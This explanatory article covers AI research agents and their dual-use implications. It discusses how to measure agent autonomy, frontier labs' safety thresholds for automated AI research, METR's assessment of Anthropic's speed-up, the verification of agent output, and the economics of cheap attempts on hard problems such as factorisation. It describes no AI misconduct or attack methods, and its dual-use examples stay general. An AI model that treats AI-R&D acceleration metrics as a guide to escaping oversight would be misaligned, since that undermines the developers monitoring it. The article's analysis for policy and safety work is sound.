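# Dual-use implications of AI agents that carry out expert research on their own

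## What research agents are and why research has both civil and military uses

A research agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans and carries out research steps with tools such as code, search, simulation or laboratory equipment. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to write prose, code and mathematics. Laboratories use agents to search the literature, write and run experiments, analyse data and suggest hypotheses, usually with a person setting the goal.

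A chatbot and a research agent can run on the same model, but the chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), an agent also uses tools, plans and performs a series of actions, keeps track of its state between them, and adapts toward a goal. If a calculation fails, a chatbot can offer an explanation, while an agent can run the calculation, read the error message, change the code and try again, perhaps forty times before a person checks its work.

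Agents can also work in teams. Jimenez and colleagues describe a team in which one agent proposes models, a critic looks for inconsistencies, another tests predictions against data, and a controller coordinates them. Their system, Denario, combines literature search, coding and data analysis in this way. In a controlled demonstration, it identified on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of unphysical behaviour.

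Specialised scientific tools, even very powerful ones, differ from research agents. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, does not count it as a scientist of any kind. People choose its problem, fix the form of its inputs and outputs, select its training data and define success. AlphaFold does not identify which protein matters or which experiment would settle a dispute about it. A research agent can use AlphaFold as a tool, much as a biologist does.

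The idea of a research agent is older than language models. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues described in 2009, represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to tell them apart, carried them out with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. It could do this only in one narrow, highly structured area of biology. Language models can be applied much more broadly, and the systems now called agents vary widely. King therefore grades autonomy separately from ability, since a closely supervised system may make a major discovery and a fully independent one may produce worthless results. His autonomy scale runs from software that performs only the calculation someone requests to a system that finds important problems and pursues them with no human part in the discovery.

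Judging how independently an agent works depends heavily on counting interventions, meaning human corrections or instructions that come after the agent has started a task. King points out that replacing a bottle of reagent is a smaller contribution than supplying the decisive idea. A system gets too much credit when experts repair its reasoning without saying so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention.

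### One project, six phases

To say which parts of research an agent does, one needs a list of them, and the research institute Epoch AI published one in June 2026. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company's researchers into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the United States by their tasks, but whose entry for computer researchers is too vague to be much use here. Epoch AI drew up the phases for AI research, but they fit the work of an ordinary laboratory with little change.

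Suppose a company wants a lithium-ion battery with more energy per kilogram so that its delivery vans can carry more freight. It must first *decide* what to work on, such as a new electrode or a better electrolyte (the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes), and how much money and laboratory time each option deserves. An agent can read several thousand papers and rank the options, but whether it should make the choice is a separate question. OpenAI has sorted its own agents' output by these phases, and high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of the total. The company must then *design* the project by turning the choice into a specification that states which additives to test, at what concentrations, against what comparison cell, and how many charging cycles the battery must survive to count as a success.

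In the *build* phase, an AI laboratory produces code and datasets. The battery company also needs code for its simulations and data from past tests, but it needs cells as well, which a technician or a robot has to assemble. Epoch AI divides the next phase, the *run*, into three parts at an AI company: monitoring experiments and rescuing those that go wrong, maintaining the hardware, and keeping models available to users. The first two have obvious counterparts on a battery test bench, where cells charge and discharge for weeks. An agent can monitor every channel through the night, but it can't make the cells age faster by doing so, and a thousand more agents suggesting experiments would only lengthen the queue for the bench.

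Next someone has to *analyse* the measurements to work out whether an apparent gain is real or comes from a badly calibrated instrument. Finally the team must *communicate* the findings to whoever decides on the next round, which starts the cycle again.

Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective and its list a first attempt. It also says that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture. For example, agents that share data directly may not need a memo of key findings. The list is still useful for making claims about AI research more precise. "AI does half the research" could mean that agents write nearly all the code but choose none of the questions, or it could mean a very different division of work, with different effects on the speed of research and on human control.

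### Two senses of dual use

A battery that stores more energy per kilogram is useful in a delivery van and also keeps a drone in the air for longer. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), includes denser batteries for unmanned craft in a short list of advances that could disturb military deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making it look futile or too damaging to the attacker.

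This is dual use in its older sense, in which one piece of knowledge serves both civil and military ends. Pruet and colleagues give historical cases, including the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that let ships determine their longitude. Navies also used it to reach countries they couldn't reach before. Steamships and quinine, the malaria drug, likewise extended the reach of European armies.

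The other sense contrasts protection with harm. King notes that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. Better chemical synthesis similarly helps people make both medicines and toxic substances. This distinction is separate from the one between civil and military uses, since an army's vaccine programme is protective and a criminal who shuts down a hospital's computers does harm. A rule written with foreign armies in mind may do little about such a criminal.

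Finished products are comparatively easy to classify. China's list of dual-use goods includes rechargeable lithium-ion batteries with an energy density of 300 watt-hours per kilogram or more, as quoted in SMM's *China Suspends Lithium Battery and Material Export Controls for One Year*. Such limits change with politics and technology, but at any given time an exporter can compare the figure on a battery's data sheet with the current limit. China has extended its suspension of the battery controls to 10 January 2027 while it negotiates with Washington, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, raised its own battery limit from 300 to 350 watt-hours per kilogram in December 2015, as *Agreement Reached Under Wassenaar Arrangement to Raise Energy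 Density Limits* (2016) records, presumably because ordinary products were catching up.

No data sheet can specify in advance what research will produce. Halfway through the van project, there is some code, a table of measurements and a hunch about an additive. Nobody knows yet whether the cell will reach 280 or 320 watt-hours per kilogram, since finding out is the purpose of the work. Larger surprises are common too. Pruet and colleagues observe that many of the most important disruptions were unexpected, including the gene-editing technique CRISPR and the quantum algorithms that could break encryption.

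The method does not reveal the purpose of the research either. Many automated laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, a procedure suited to expensive experiments. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next experiment by balancing conditions with good predicted results against conditions where the prediction is uncertain. The quantity to improve might be the yield of a reaction, the stability of a material or the performance of a protein. The algorithm is the same in each case, and it is the same whether the result will be used in a van or a drone. A finished 280-watt-hour cell also has the same properties whoever buys it, but the agent that helped to develop it can be given a new instruction that afternoon and start on something else with the same tools.

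Most of this is also true of human chemists, but a chemist who moves into weapons work needs time, colleagues and usually a new employer, and people notice. Pruet and colleagues argue that science's dependence on people determined how fast it moved, required massive investment and gave rivals some transparency, which helped to keep the peace. Software agents are easier to copy and coordinate than scientists, and their work may leave little for an outsider to see.

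Research agents can still be controlled, but all this changes what there is to control. King thinks the distinctive danger comes from combining knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution in one automated system, and would restrict dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than whole fields of science. On that view, a battery agent that only suggests recipes calls for much less caution than one with a purchasing account and a robot arm, even if the same model runs both.

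### Agents that improve AI and agents that advance other sciences

Some of the most striking reports about research agents concern research on AI itself, but readers easily take them as reports about science in general. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It defines AI research and development, or AI R&D, as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including collecting data, developing training procedures, designing better hardware and making new tools for models to use. AI R&D automation is any use of AI that speeds this work up. OpenAI's research intern is an example, so its record provides little direct evidence about agents' research on batteries or drugs.

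Progress in automating AI research could diverge from progress in automating other work for practical reasons. Much AI research is done on computers, where an experiment is a program and its result may be a score. AI companies also have detailed records of how their own researchers work, which they can use to train the next model, but they have nothing comparable for most other industries. Toner and colleagues think a company could conceivably automate AI R&D completely and still lack the data to make the resulting system useful elsewhere.

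Agents can speed up AI research, which leads to better general models sooner, and laboratories in other fields can then use those models as their own agents. The workshop's participants disagreed about the last step. Some thought it obvious that a system good enough to do AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to fall well short without costly efforts to gather data and adapt it to each new field.

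How soon automation inside AI companies has effects outside them depends largely on two properties. The first is sample efficiency, which is how well a system learns a new task from limited data. A system might need results from twenty test cells to become useful, or from twenty thousand. The second is serial experimentation, which is the need to see one result before designing the next trial. If a cell takes four months to show that it is failing, even a brilliant agent must wait four months, unless a simulation can replace the test. Where such waits persist, the effects outside AI companies will lag behind the automation inside them, and governments could use that time to respond.

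Pruet and colleagues offer some evidence for the optimists. They report that marked improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to arrive together, so the first model to cross one threshold may well cross many. However, these tasks can all be done on a computer, and progress has been fastest where answers are clearly right or wrong. It is not yet clear that models can do even office work to a professional standard. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial on real work tasks in which none of six models, including the strongest public ones, met the employee standard. It remains unclear how far the pattern extends to laboratory work, such as testing ageing batteries.

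### From a result to a military effect

Even if the battery works in a laboratory, it has no effect on a battlefield until it becomes part of a fielded capability, meaning a weapon, sensor or defence that its makers have built, tested and delivered and that its users have learned to operate. A factory has to make thousands of identical cells, a drone manufacturer has to fit them into an aircraft, a ministry has to buy the aircraft, and crews have to work out how to use an extra hour of flight. Research agents might shorten the search for the cell without changing most of these later steps.

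Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared an unprepared force to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Andrew Lohn takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report listed on CSET's *CyberAI* page. He argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit, and that any claim of one must explain how AI leads to an advantage and then to victory.

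The offence-defence balance is whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more, counting cost and time. Many advances help both. Longer flights, for example, help a force hunting for targets as well as one watching its own border. Pruet and colleagues expect denser batteries to strengthen a defender's ability to make an attack fail, but also to put pressure on the forces that a country relies on for deterrence. Timing can reverse the balance. If an agent finds a flaw in widely used software, the advantage goes to the owner if they repair it before an intruder exploits it, and otherwise to the intruder. Because the balance depends on the particular advance, its price and the date, it makes little sense to ask whether research agents in general favour attack.

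Assessing research agents requires answering several questions, roughly in this order. What work can agents complete without help? If research becomes cheaper, how many more useful results will follow, given that some steps will stay slow? Which of those results could lead to weapons, cyber intrusions, medicines or defences, and whom would they favour? Would whoever obtained them first keep the lead once rivals responded? When might agents be able to do expert research on their own, and how reliable is the forecast? Who should be allowed to use these agents?

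## How to test whether agents complete expert research without help

The statement "agents can do expert research on their own" is too vague to test. The battery company could replace it with a specific test that an agent could fail and another laboratory could repeat. Someone draws 100 tasks at random from those in last year's project log that took an experienced electrochemist one or two working days. The agent must finish at least 80 of them without an intervention, for less than $500 each, and two electrochemists who don't know who did the work must accept the results.

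The result of a test depends on every condition it sets, including task length and the required success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need, because an agent may finish a two-day task in ten minutes or spend a weekend on it. Longer tasks usually give an agent more chances to go wrong, so a success rate means little without a task length. Together, the two give a time horizon, which many forecasts use. The required success rate depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it. An agent that suggests additives can be wrong nineteen times in twenty if a cheap test weeds out the bad ones, but an agent that watches charging cells overnight for overheating has to be right nearly every time.

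A count of interventions can miss human help because it includes only what people do after the agent has started. A researcher who spends a morning writing four pages of instructions and then leaves the agent alone has made no interventions, although those pages may contain the hardest thinking in the project. A good test therefore records both the starting instructions and any later corrections.

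The choice of tasks also affects what a test can show. When OpenAI published case studies of its GPT-5 model in science in 2025, it called them curated illustrations and warned that they did not capture the full range of failures. Such cases can show that a result is possible, but not how often it happens. Evaluators can estimate a success rate by drawing tasks at random from a log of real work, but the rate applies only to the kind of work in the log. For example, a high score on one company's battery research is weak evidence of how an agent would perform on drug trials.

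The claim should also state how many times the agent was run and what the runs cost, since keeping the best of fifty answers tests something different from running the agent once. Finally, the test needs a way to check whether the work is right. A human expert, another AI model, a computer program or a physical experiment can provide that check, and each can be wrong in different ways.

### Milestones and safety thresholds

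OpenAI aims to follow its research intern with an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) under human supervision. The intern is given tasks that someone has already specified, while the automated researcher would presumably have to work out which tasks are worth specifying. Neither definition includes a success rate, a limit on interventions or a price, so an agent could qualify as an intern whether it finished one in ten three-day tasks or nine in ten.

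AI companies also set thresholds for AI research in their safety frameworks, which commit them to extra precautions once their models reach certain capabilities. A new version of Anthropic's framework took effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) restates the framework's threshold for AI research as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution explains the increase, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

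OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set two levels in the frameworks they published in 2025. Both companies revise these documents, so the current wording may differ. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" required either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. One of Google DeepMind's levels was a substantial acceleration of AI progress beyond historical rates. The other was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. This last threshold comes closest to the everyday meaning of "without help" and is the only one of the four that mentions cost.

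Some of these definitions concern what an agent can finish, and others concern how fast a whole company works. A company could double its speed even if its agents never complete a project alone, as long as they take over enough of the debugging and waiting.

Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent months investigating how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Yet in August Anthropic had found no part of its AI research that Claude carried out fully autonomously.

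That finding comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July, grouped them into several hundred types and graded each type on Epoch AI's scale of automation. Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by the human time they take, so thousands of trivial tasks don't swamp the result. Its weakness is that Claude investigated how the tasks were done and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

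Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is disputed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it has. The company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up, but less than double. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the company was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

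An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the measurement can't settle whether the true figure is above or below 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a wider range, roughly 1.3 to 3, for METR's overall conclusion about capabilities. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

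### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published two studies of its own agents that deal more directly with task completion. The first, from September, used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the agents still needed a lot of steering on harder work. Researchers intervened in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

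OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, but it could have a large effect on the reported success rate. Suppose that 30 tasks in 100 have no clear outcome and that agents succeed at 35 of the other 70. The reported rate would be 50%, while the true rate could be from 35% to 65%. The excluded tasks probably include a disproportionate share of research without a clear right answer.

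In November OpenAI published *The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention. They finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also varied greatly with the type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Part of the gap may be because monitoring mostly means spotting when a familiar curve goes wrong, whereas code for running models has to fit into a large existing system and stay fast and correct under load.

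OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the agents may not have become twice as good at two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. For example, agents that work only on monitoring and serving code, and don't improve at all, would have an overall success rate of 52% if researchers divided their requests equally between the two. The rate would rise to about 66% if researchers learned from experience and made three quarters of their requests about monitoring.

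The published trend could also understate the improvement if the tasks within a time band became harder. In September OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. The direct remedy is to run each new model on a fixed set of real tasks, with the original files and tools preserved. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with its data. I would still be surprised if task selection explained all of the doubling in one band and the near tripling in the next, but the exact size of the improvement is unknown.

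### Activity is easier to count than results

By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. These figures measure how long agents ran, so they don't establish that the research staff had in effect grown several times over. Four agents that spend the day repeating the same failed experiment also add four hours of runtime for every hour that passes.

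Spending has the same problem. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, while the 90th percentile rose from $7,000 to $23,000. Spending rose much more steeply than runtime, and OpenAI offers a shift to more expensive models as one explanation.

Code is closer to a product, but it is not a research result. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of the job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Assuming each line is as good as before, Kwa still concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

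OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. This shows that respondents find the agents valuable, but not that the agents can work without help. Such surveys are also unreliable. METR (2026) concluded in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people are known to answer such questions inaccurately.

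How often researchers ask other people for help may be more informative. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. The agents have replaced human help that researchers demonstrably used to need.

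There is less evidence that agents can choose what to investigate, which an automated AI researcher would have to do. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

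### Three tasks in a row

Most projects consist of several tasks, each depending on the one before. Suppose a project has three tasks of two to four hours each, an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one, and success at one has no effect on the others. The chance that all three succeed is 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46, or about 10%. At 79% per task it would be 49%, so a moderate gain in reliability on each task greatly raises the chance of completing a whole project.

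Agents can do better if they recover from errors. If an agent notices every failure and gets one more attempt with the same chance of success, it completes each task with a probability of 1 − 0.54², or 71%, and the project with a probability of 36%. A third attempt at each task raises the project's probability of success to 60%. But if the agent notices only half of its failures and gets one retry, the project succeeds 20% of the time. Retries also help little when the cause of the failure persists, such as when the agent lacks a fact it needs.

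Independence is a strong assumption too. The 46% average could come from an even mix of easy projects, where each task succeeds 80% of the time, and hard ones, where each succeeds 12% of the time. An agent would then complete three tasks in a row in about 26% of projects, almost all of them easy.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that multiplying success rates underestimates how often agents complete longer tasks. At a 46% success rate, agents would complete two independent tasks 21% of the time, but they completed 35% of tasks that were about twice as long. They may be recovering from mistakes, or their failures may cluster in difficult projects. Researchers may also hand over only those long tasks that look unusually tractable.

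Human checks change the result more than anything else. If a researcher inspects the work after each task and repairs every error without making a mistake, every project succeeds, with an average of 1.6 repairs, but only 10% of projects need no repair. The same laboratory could therefore report a success rate of 100% or 10%, depending on whether it counts repaired projects, and a press release is likely to give the higher figure.

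### Wrong answers that look right

These tests work only if someone can tell a success from a failure. Suppose an agent does 100 analyses and gets 46 right, and a reviewer accepts all of those and catches four fifths of the 54 wrong ones. The reviewer still accepts about 11 wrong analyses, so almost one in five of the accepted results is wrong. If the reviewer is a model that tends to miss the same errors as the agent, that share could be much higher.

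ChemCrow, a 2023 system, gave a language model a set of expert chemistry tools. When GPT-4 evaluated the outcomes, it could not reliably tell correct ones from flawed ones. Newer models are far better reviewers, but it is still common to use a language model to grade an agent's work.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) looked at what outsiders could check in 24 published systems, most of them for computational research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (records of what the program did) needed to reproduce a run. The share with any reported method for checking that a result was new was also 38%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the sample is small and the people who classified the systems agreed less often about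 novelty checks than about released files.

Nine of the systems ran a closed loop, in which the results of one round determine the next. Seven of these mostly re-ran experiments mechanically, and the developers of an eighth reported validation that no outsider had checked. The only one with external validation inside the loop was CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that does not use a language model. Ding and colleagues did not set out to survey laboratories, so such systems may exist elsewhere. Still, the claim that "the AI scientist wrote a paper" often shows little more than that the system produced one.

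Even sound results can accumulate faster than people can check them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make real progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, plus proposals for untested experiments in a sixth. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

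By the battery company's test, this is impressive for how little people had to intervene, but the output hasn't been fully checked. Its success rate will be unknown until someone reads that output. Other scientists who use AI have the same problem on a smaller scale. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, nearly half of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

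### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematics provides striking evidence of unaided research. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66% of them do, up from the previous record of about 42%. The employee left every mathematical choice to the model, which generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and reviewers checked it for gaps.

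In September about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that the three-dimensional equations can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. The proof does not cover the version without such a force, which most people mean by the Navier-Stokes problem. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for the run.

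How independently an agent worked depends partly on where its direction came from, because an agent that needs no help with a proof may still have benefited from someone's knowledge of which approach was promising. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on closely related results with the help of AI agents. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

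Both results were checked with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Translating and checking the Navier-Stokes proof took another 17 hours. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the agents about the argument. Proofs that haven't been formally checked can still contain errors. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

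An unreliable agent can succeed by trying many times if it has a reliable checker that takes little compute to run. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, independently of the others. After 5,000 attempts, there is over a 99% chance that at least one proof is correct, and the agent can use Lean to identify it. Without a checker, the agent would still produce about five correct proofs on average, but it wouldn't know which of the 5,000 they were. The retries in the three-task example therefore work best in mathematics, where the agent can detect every failure with little compute.

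Success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence about fields where checking is slow, even though the reasoning ability behind it is real and may well carry over. Some other results are also quick to check, such as whether an attempt to break into a test network worked, but a new protein has to be tested in a laboratory.

### Results that need a laboratory

Several systems have tested their ideas in physical experiments. In 2020, a mobile robot searched for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive a reaction, by varying ten quantities at once. Coscientist, from 2023, used a language model to design chemical reactions and run them with laboratory tools. Such systems have an advantage over those that only write papers, because how well an agent describes a reaction doesn't affect whether it works.

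Testing agents on physical experiments still requires judgment, though. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later disputed what the lab had made, in part because they doubted its automated analysis. Laboratories commonly identify a powder by the pattern it produces when it scatters X-rays, but similar materials can produce similar patterns.

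A test of laboratory research therefore needs an independent measurement, preferably by people who did not build the system, and a record of every failed attempt. It also takes time. If the battery agent predicts that a new cell will survive 2,000 charging cycles and the test bench manages five cycles a day, a direct check takes 400 days. Harsher tests can give an earlier indication, but someone then has to show that the cells that fail under harsh conditions are also the ones that fail, more slowly, in a van.

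## How to estimate what cheaper research yields

How much anyone gains from easily generated ideas depends on how hard it is to sort the good ones from the bad. An agent might suggest ten thousand battery additives in an afternoon, but each would still have to go through slow bench tests. A mathematician with ten thousand ideas for a faster algorithm, however, can try most of them on a computer the same day.

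Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) put rough prices on this in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. Pruet is also the first author of OpenAI's paper on international security, so agreement between the two papers is not independent support. Planners used to assume that ten thousand attempts at a hard scientific problem would cost far too much, so they hired the best specialists they could find and chose each attempt carefully. Generous and colleagues think this assumption no longer holds for cheap-to-check problems, whose proposed solutions can be tested quickly and at low cost.

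The paper's example is factorisation, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a larger number. Much encryption is secure only as long as nobody can do this quickly for very large numbers. Suppose six experts from different branches of mathematics look for a faster method. Each earns $20,000 a month, and together they produce one idea a year that is promising but unlikely to work. That idea costs $1.44 million in salaries, which the paper rounds to "perhaps a million dollars". Real teams would be slower. Agents can generate and test a thousand new factorisation algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

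### The break-even odds

Generous and colleagues conclude that agents are worth using even if their odds per try are "only a tiny fraction" of a good team's. The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding, so an agent breaks even with the team when its odds are lower by the same factor as its costs. At their prices of $300 for a thousand agent attempts, or $0.30 each, and $1 million for one attempt by the team, the agent breaks even when its odds are about one three-millionth of the team's.

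If the team's yearly idea has a one-in-ten chance of working, a success costs $10 million on average. The agent breaks even with the team when each of its attempts has a chance of about one in 33 million, because the 33 million attempts it then needs on average also cost $10 million. At those odds, a few hundred dollars would pay for a thousand attempts, with a 0.003% chance of success. The agent is much cheaper per success only if its odds are much better than break-even. At one in a million per attempt, for example, a success would cost $300,000.

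The $0.30 includes a quick computer test, but the result changes quickly if each idea needs a further check. The table assumes the human team pays for the same check on its own idea.

| Further cost of checking one idea | Agent's break-even odds per try, as a fraction of the team's |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3.3 million |
| $100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $1 million | 1 in 2 |

If checking an idea costs a million dollars, the agent has to be half as good as the experts at picking ideas, even though its ideas cost almost nothing. Making the ideas even cheaper would be pointless, so the laboratory should spend its money on cheaper checks or on an agent with better judgment.

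Running a rough test before the expensive one can make checking cheaper. Suppose the battery company has a simulation that costs $1 per additive and passes one candidate in a thousand to a bench test costing $10,000. The average cost per candidate is then $11.30, made up of $0.30 for the idea, $1 for the simulation and $10 as its share of the bench tests. If the simulation never rejects a good additive, the break-even odds fall from one in 100 to about one in 89,000. If it rejects half of the good ones, they fall to about one in 45,000. But if it can't tell good additives from bad, it only discards candidates at random.

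Even with the useful simulation, the company would have a queue of cells to test. A million suggestions would leave a thousand cells for the bench, and if the bench has 200 channels and each test takes 400 days, testing them all would take about five and a half years.

### Where the calculation can mislead

An agent's additional attempts help only if they differ in meaningful ways from earlier ones. Attempts from one model tend to resemble one another, so the first thousand may produce most of the useful results it can find. A simple count of attempts also leaves out learning from failure, which human teams do and agents can do if they keep good records.

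Serious attempts can also cost far more than $0.30. By the upper estimate, OpenAI's Navier-Stokes run cost $10 million, which would have paid the six experts for about seven years. The agents clearly saved time, but not necessarily money.

A cheap check may not show that a method works under the conditions that matter. Anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but a method that is fast for 50-digit numbers may be too slow for the numbers of 600 digits or more that protect real messages. Showing that it stays fast takes a proof or much larger trials. Generous and colleagues' other military examples are the design of shaped charges, explosives that focus their force in one direction, and new ways to identify undersea vehicles. A computer can compare such proposals cheaply, but a navy would still have to learn whether its method works in unfamiliar water against a crew that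 is trying to hide.

Problems with easily checked solutions are common in civilian work too. Generous and colleagues mention AI systems that have found faster sorting algorithms and changed how the major chip companies lay out their chips. For such problems, they expect advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power and energy, while test ranges, laboratories and technicians should decide who has the advantage when solutions are hard to check.

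### When research is only part of the work

A laboratory's result is usually one step in a longer programme, and a simple formula gives the effect of speeding up that step alone:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the original time taken by the step that was sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that step has become. The other steps still take 1 − *f* of the original time, and the faster step now takes *f*/*s* of it. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

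Estimating how much faster research shortens a whole project requires knowing what share of the project's time the research took. Suppose agents make research ten times faster in a ten-year programme to put a better battery into an army's drones. If research took 20% of the time, it shrinks from two years to 0.2 while the other eight years stay the same, so the programme takes 8.2 years, a speed-up of 1.22. If research took 80% of the time, it shrinks from eight years to 0.8 and the programme takes 2.8 years, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even instant research would only cut the programme to eight years in the first case and two in the second.

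The slow steps are physical testing, manufacturing, procurement, training and writing doctrine (a force's agreed way of fighting). Generous and colleagues note that work on the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

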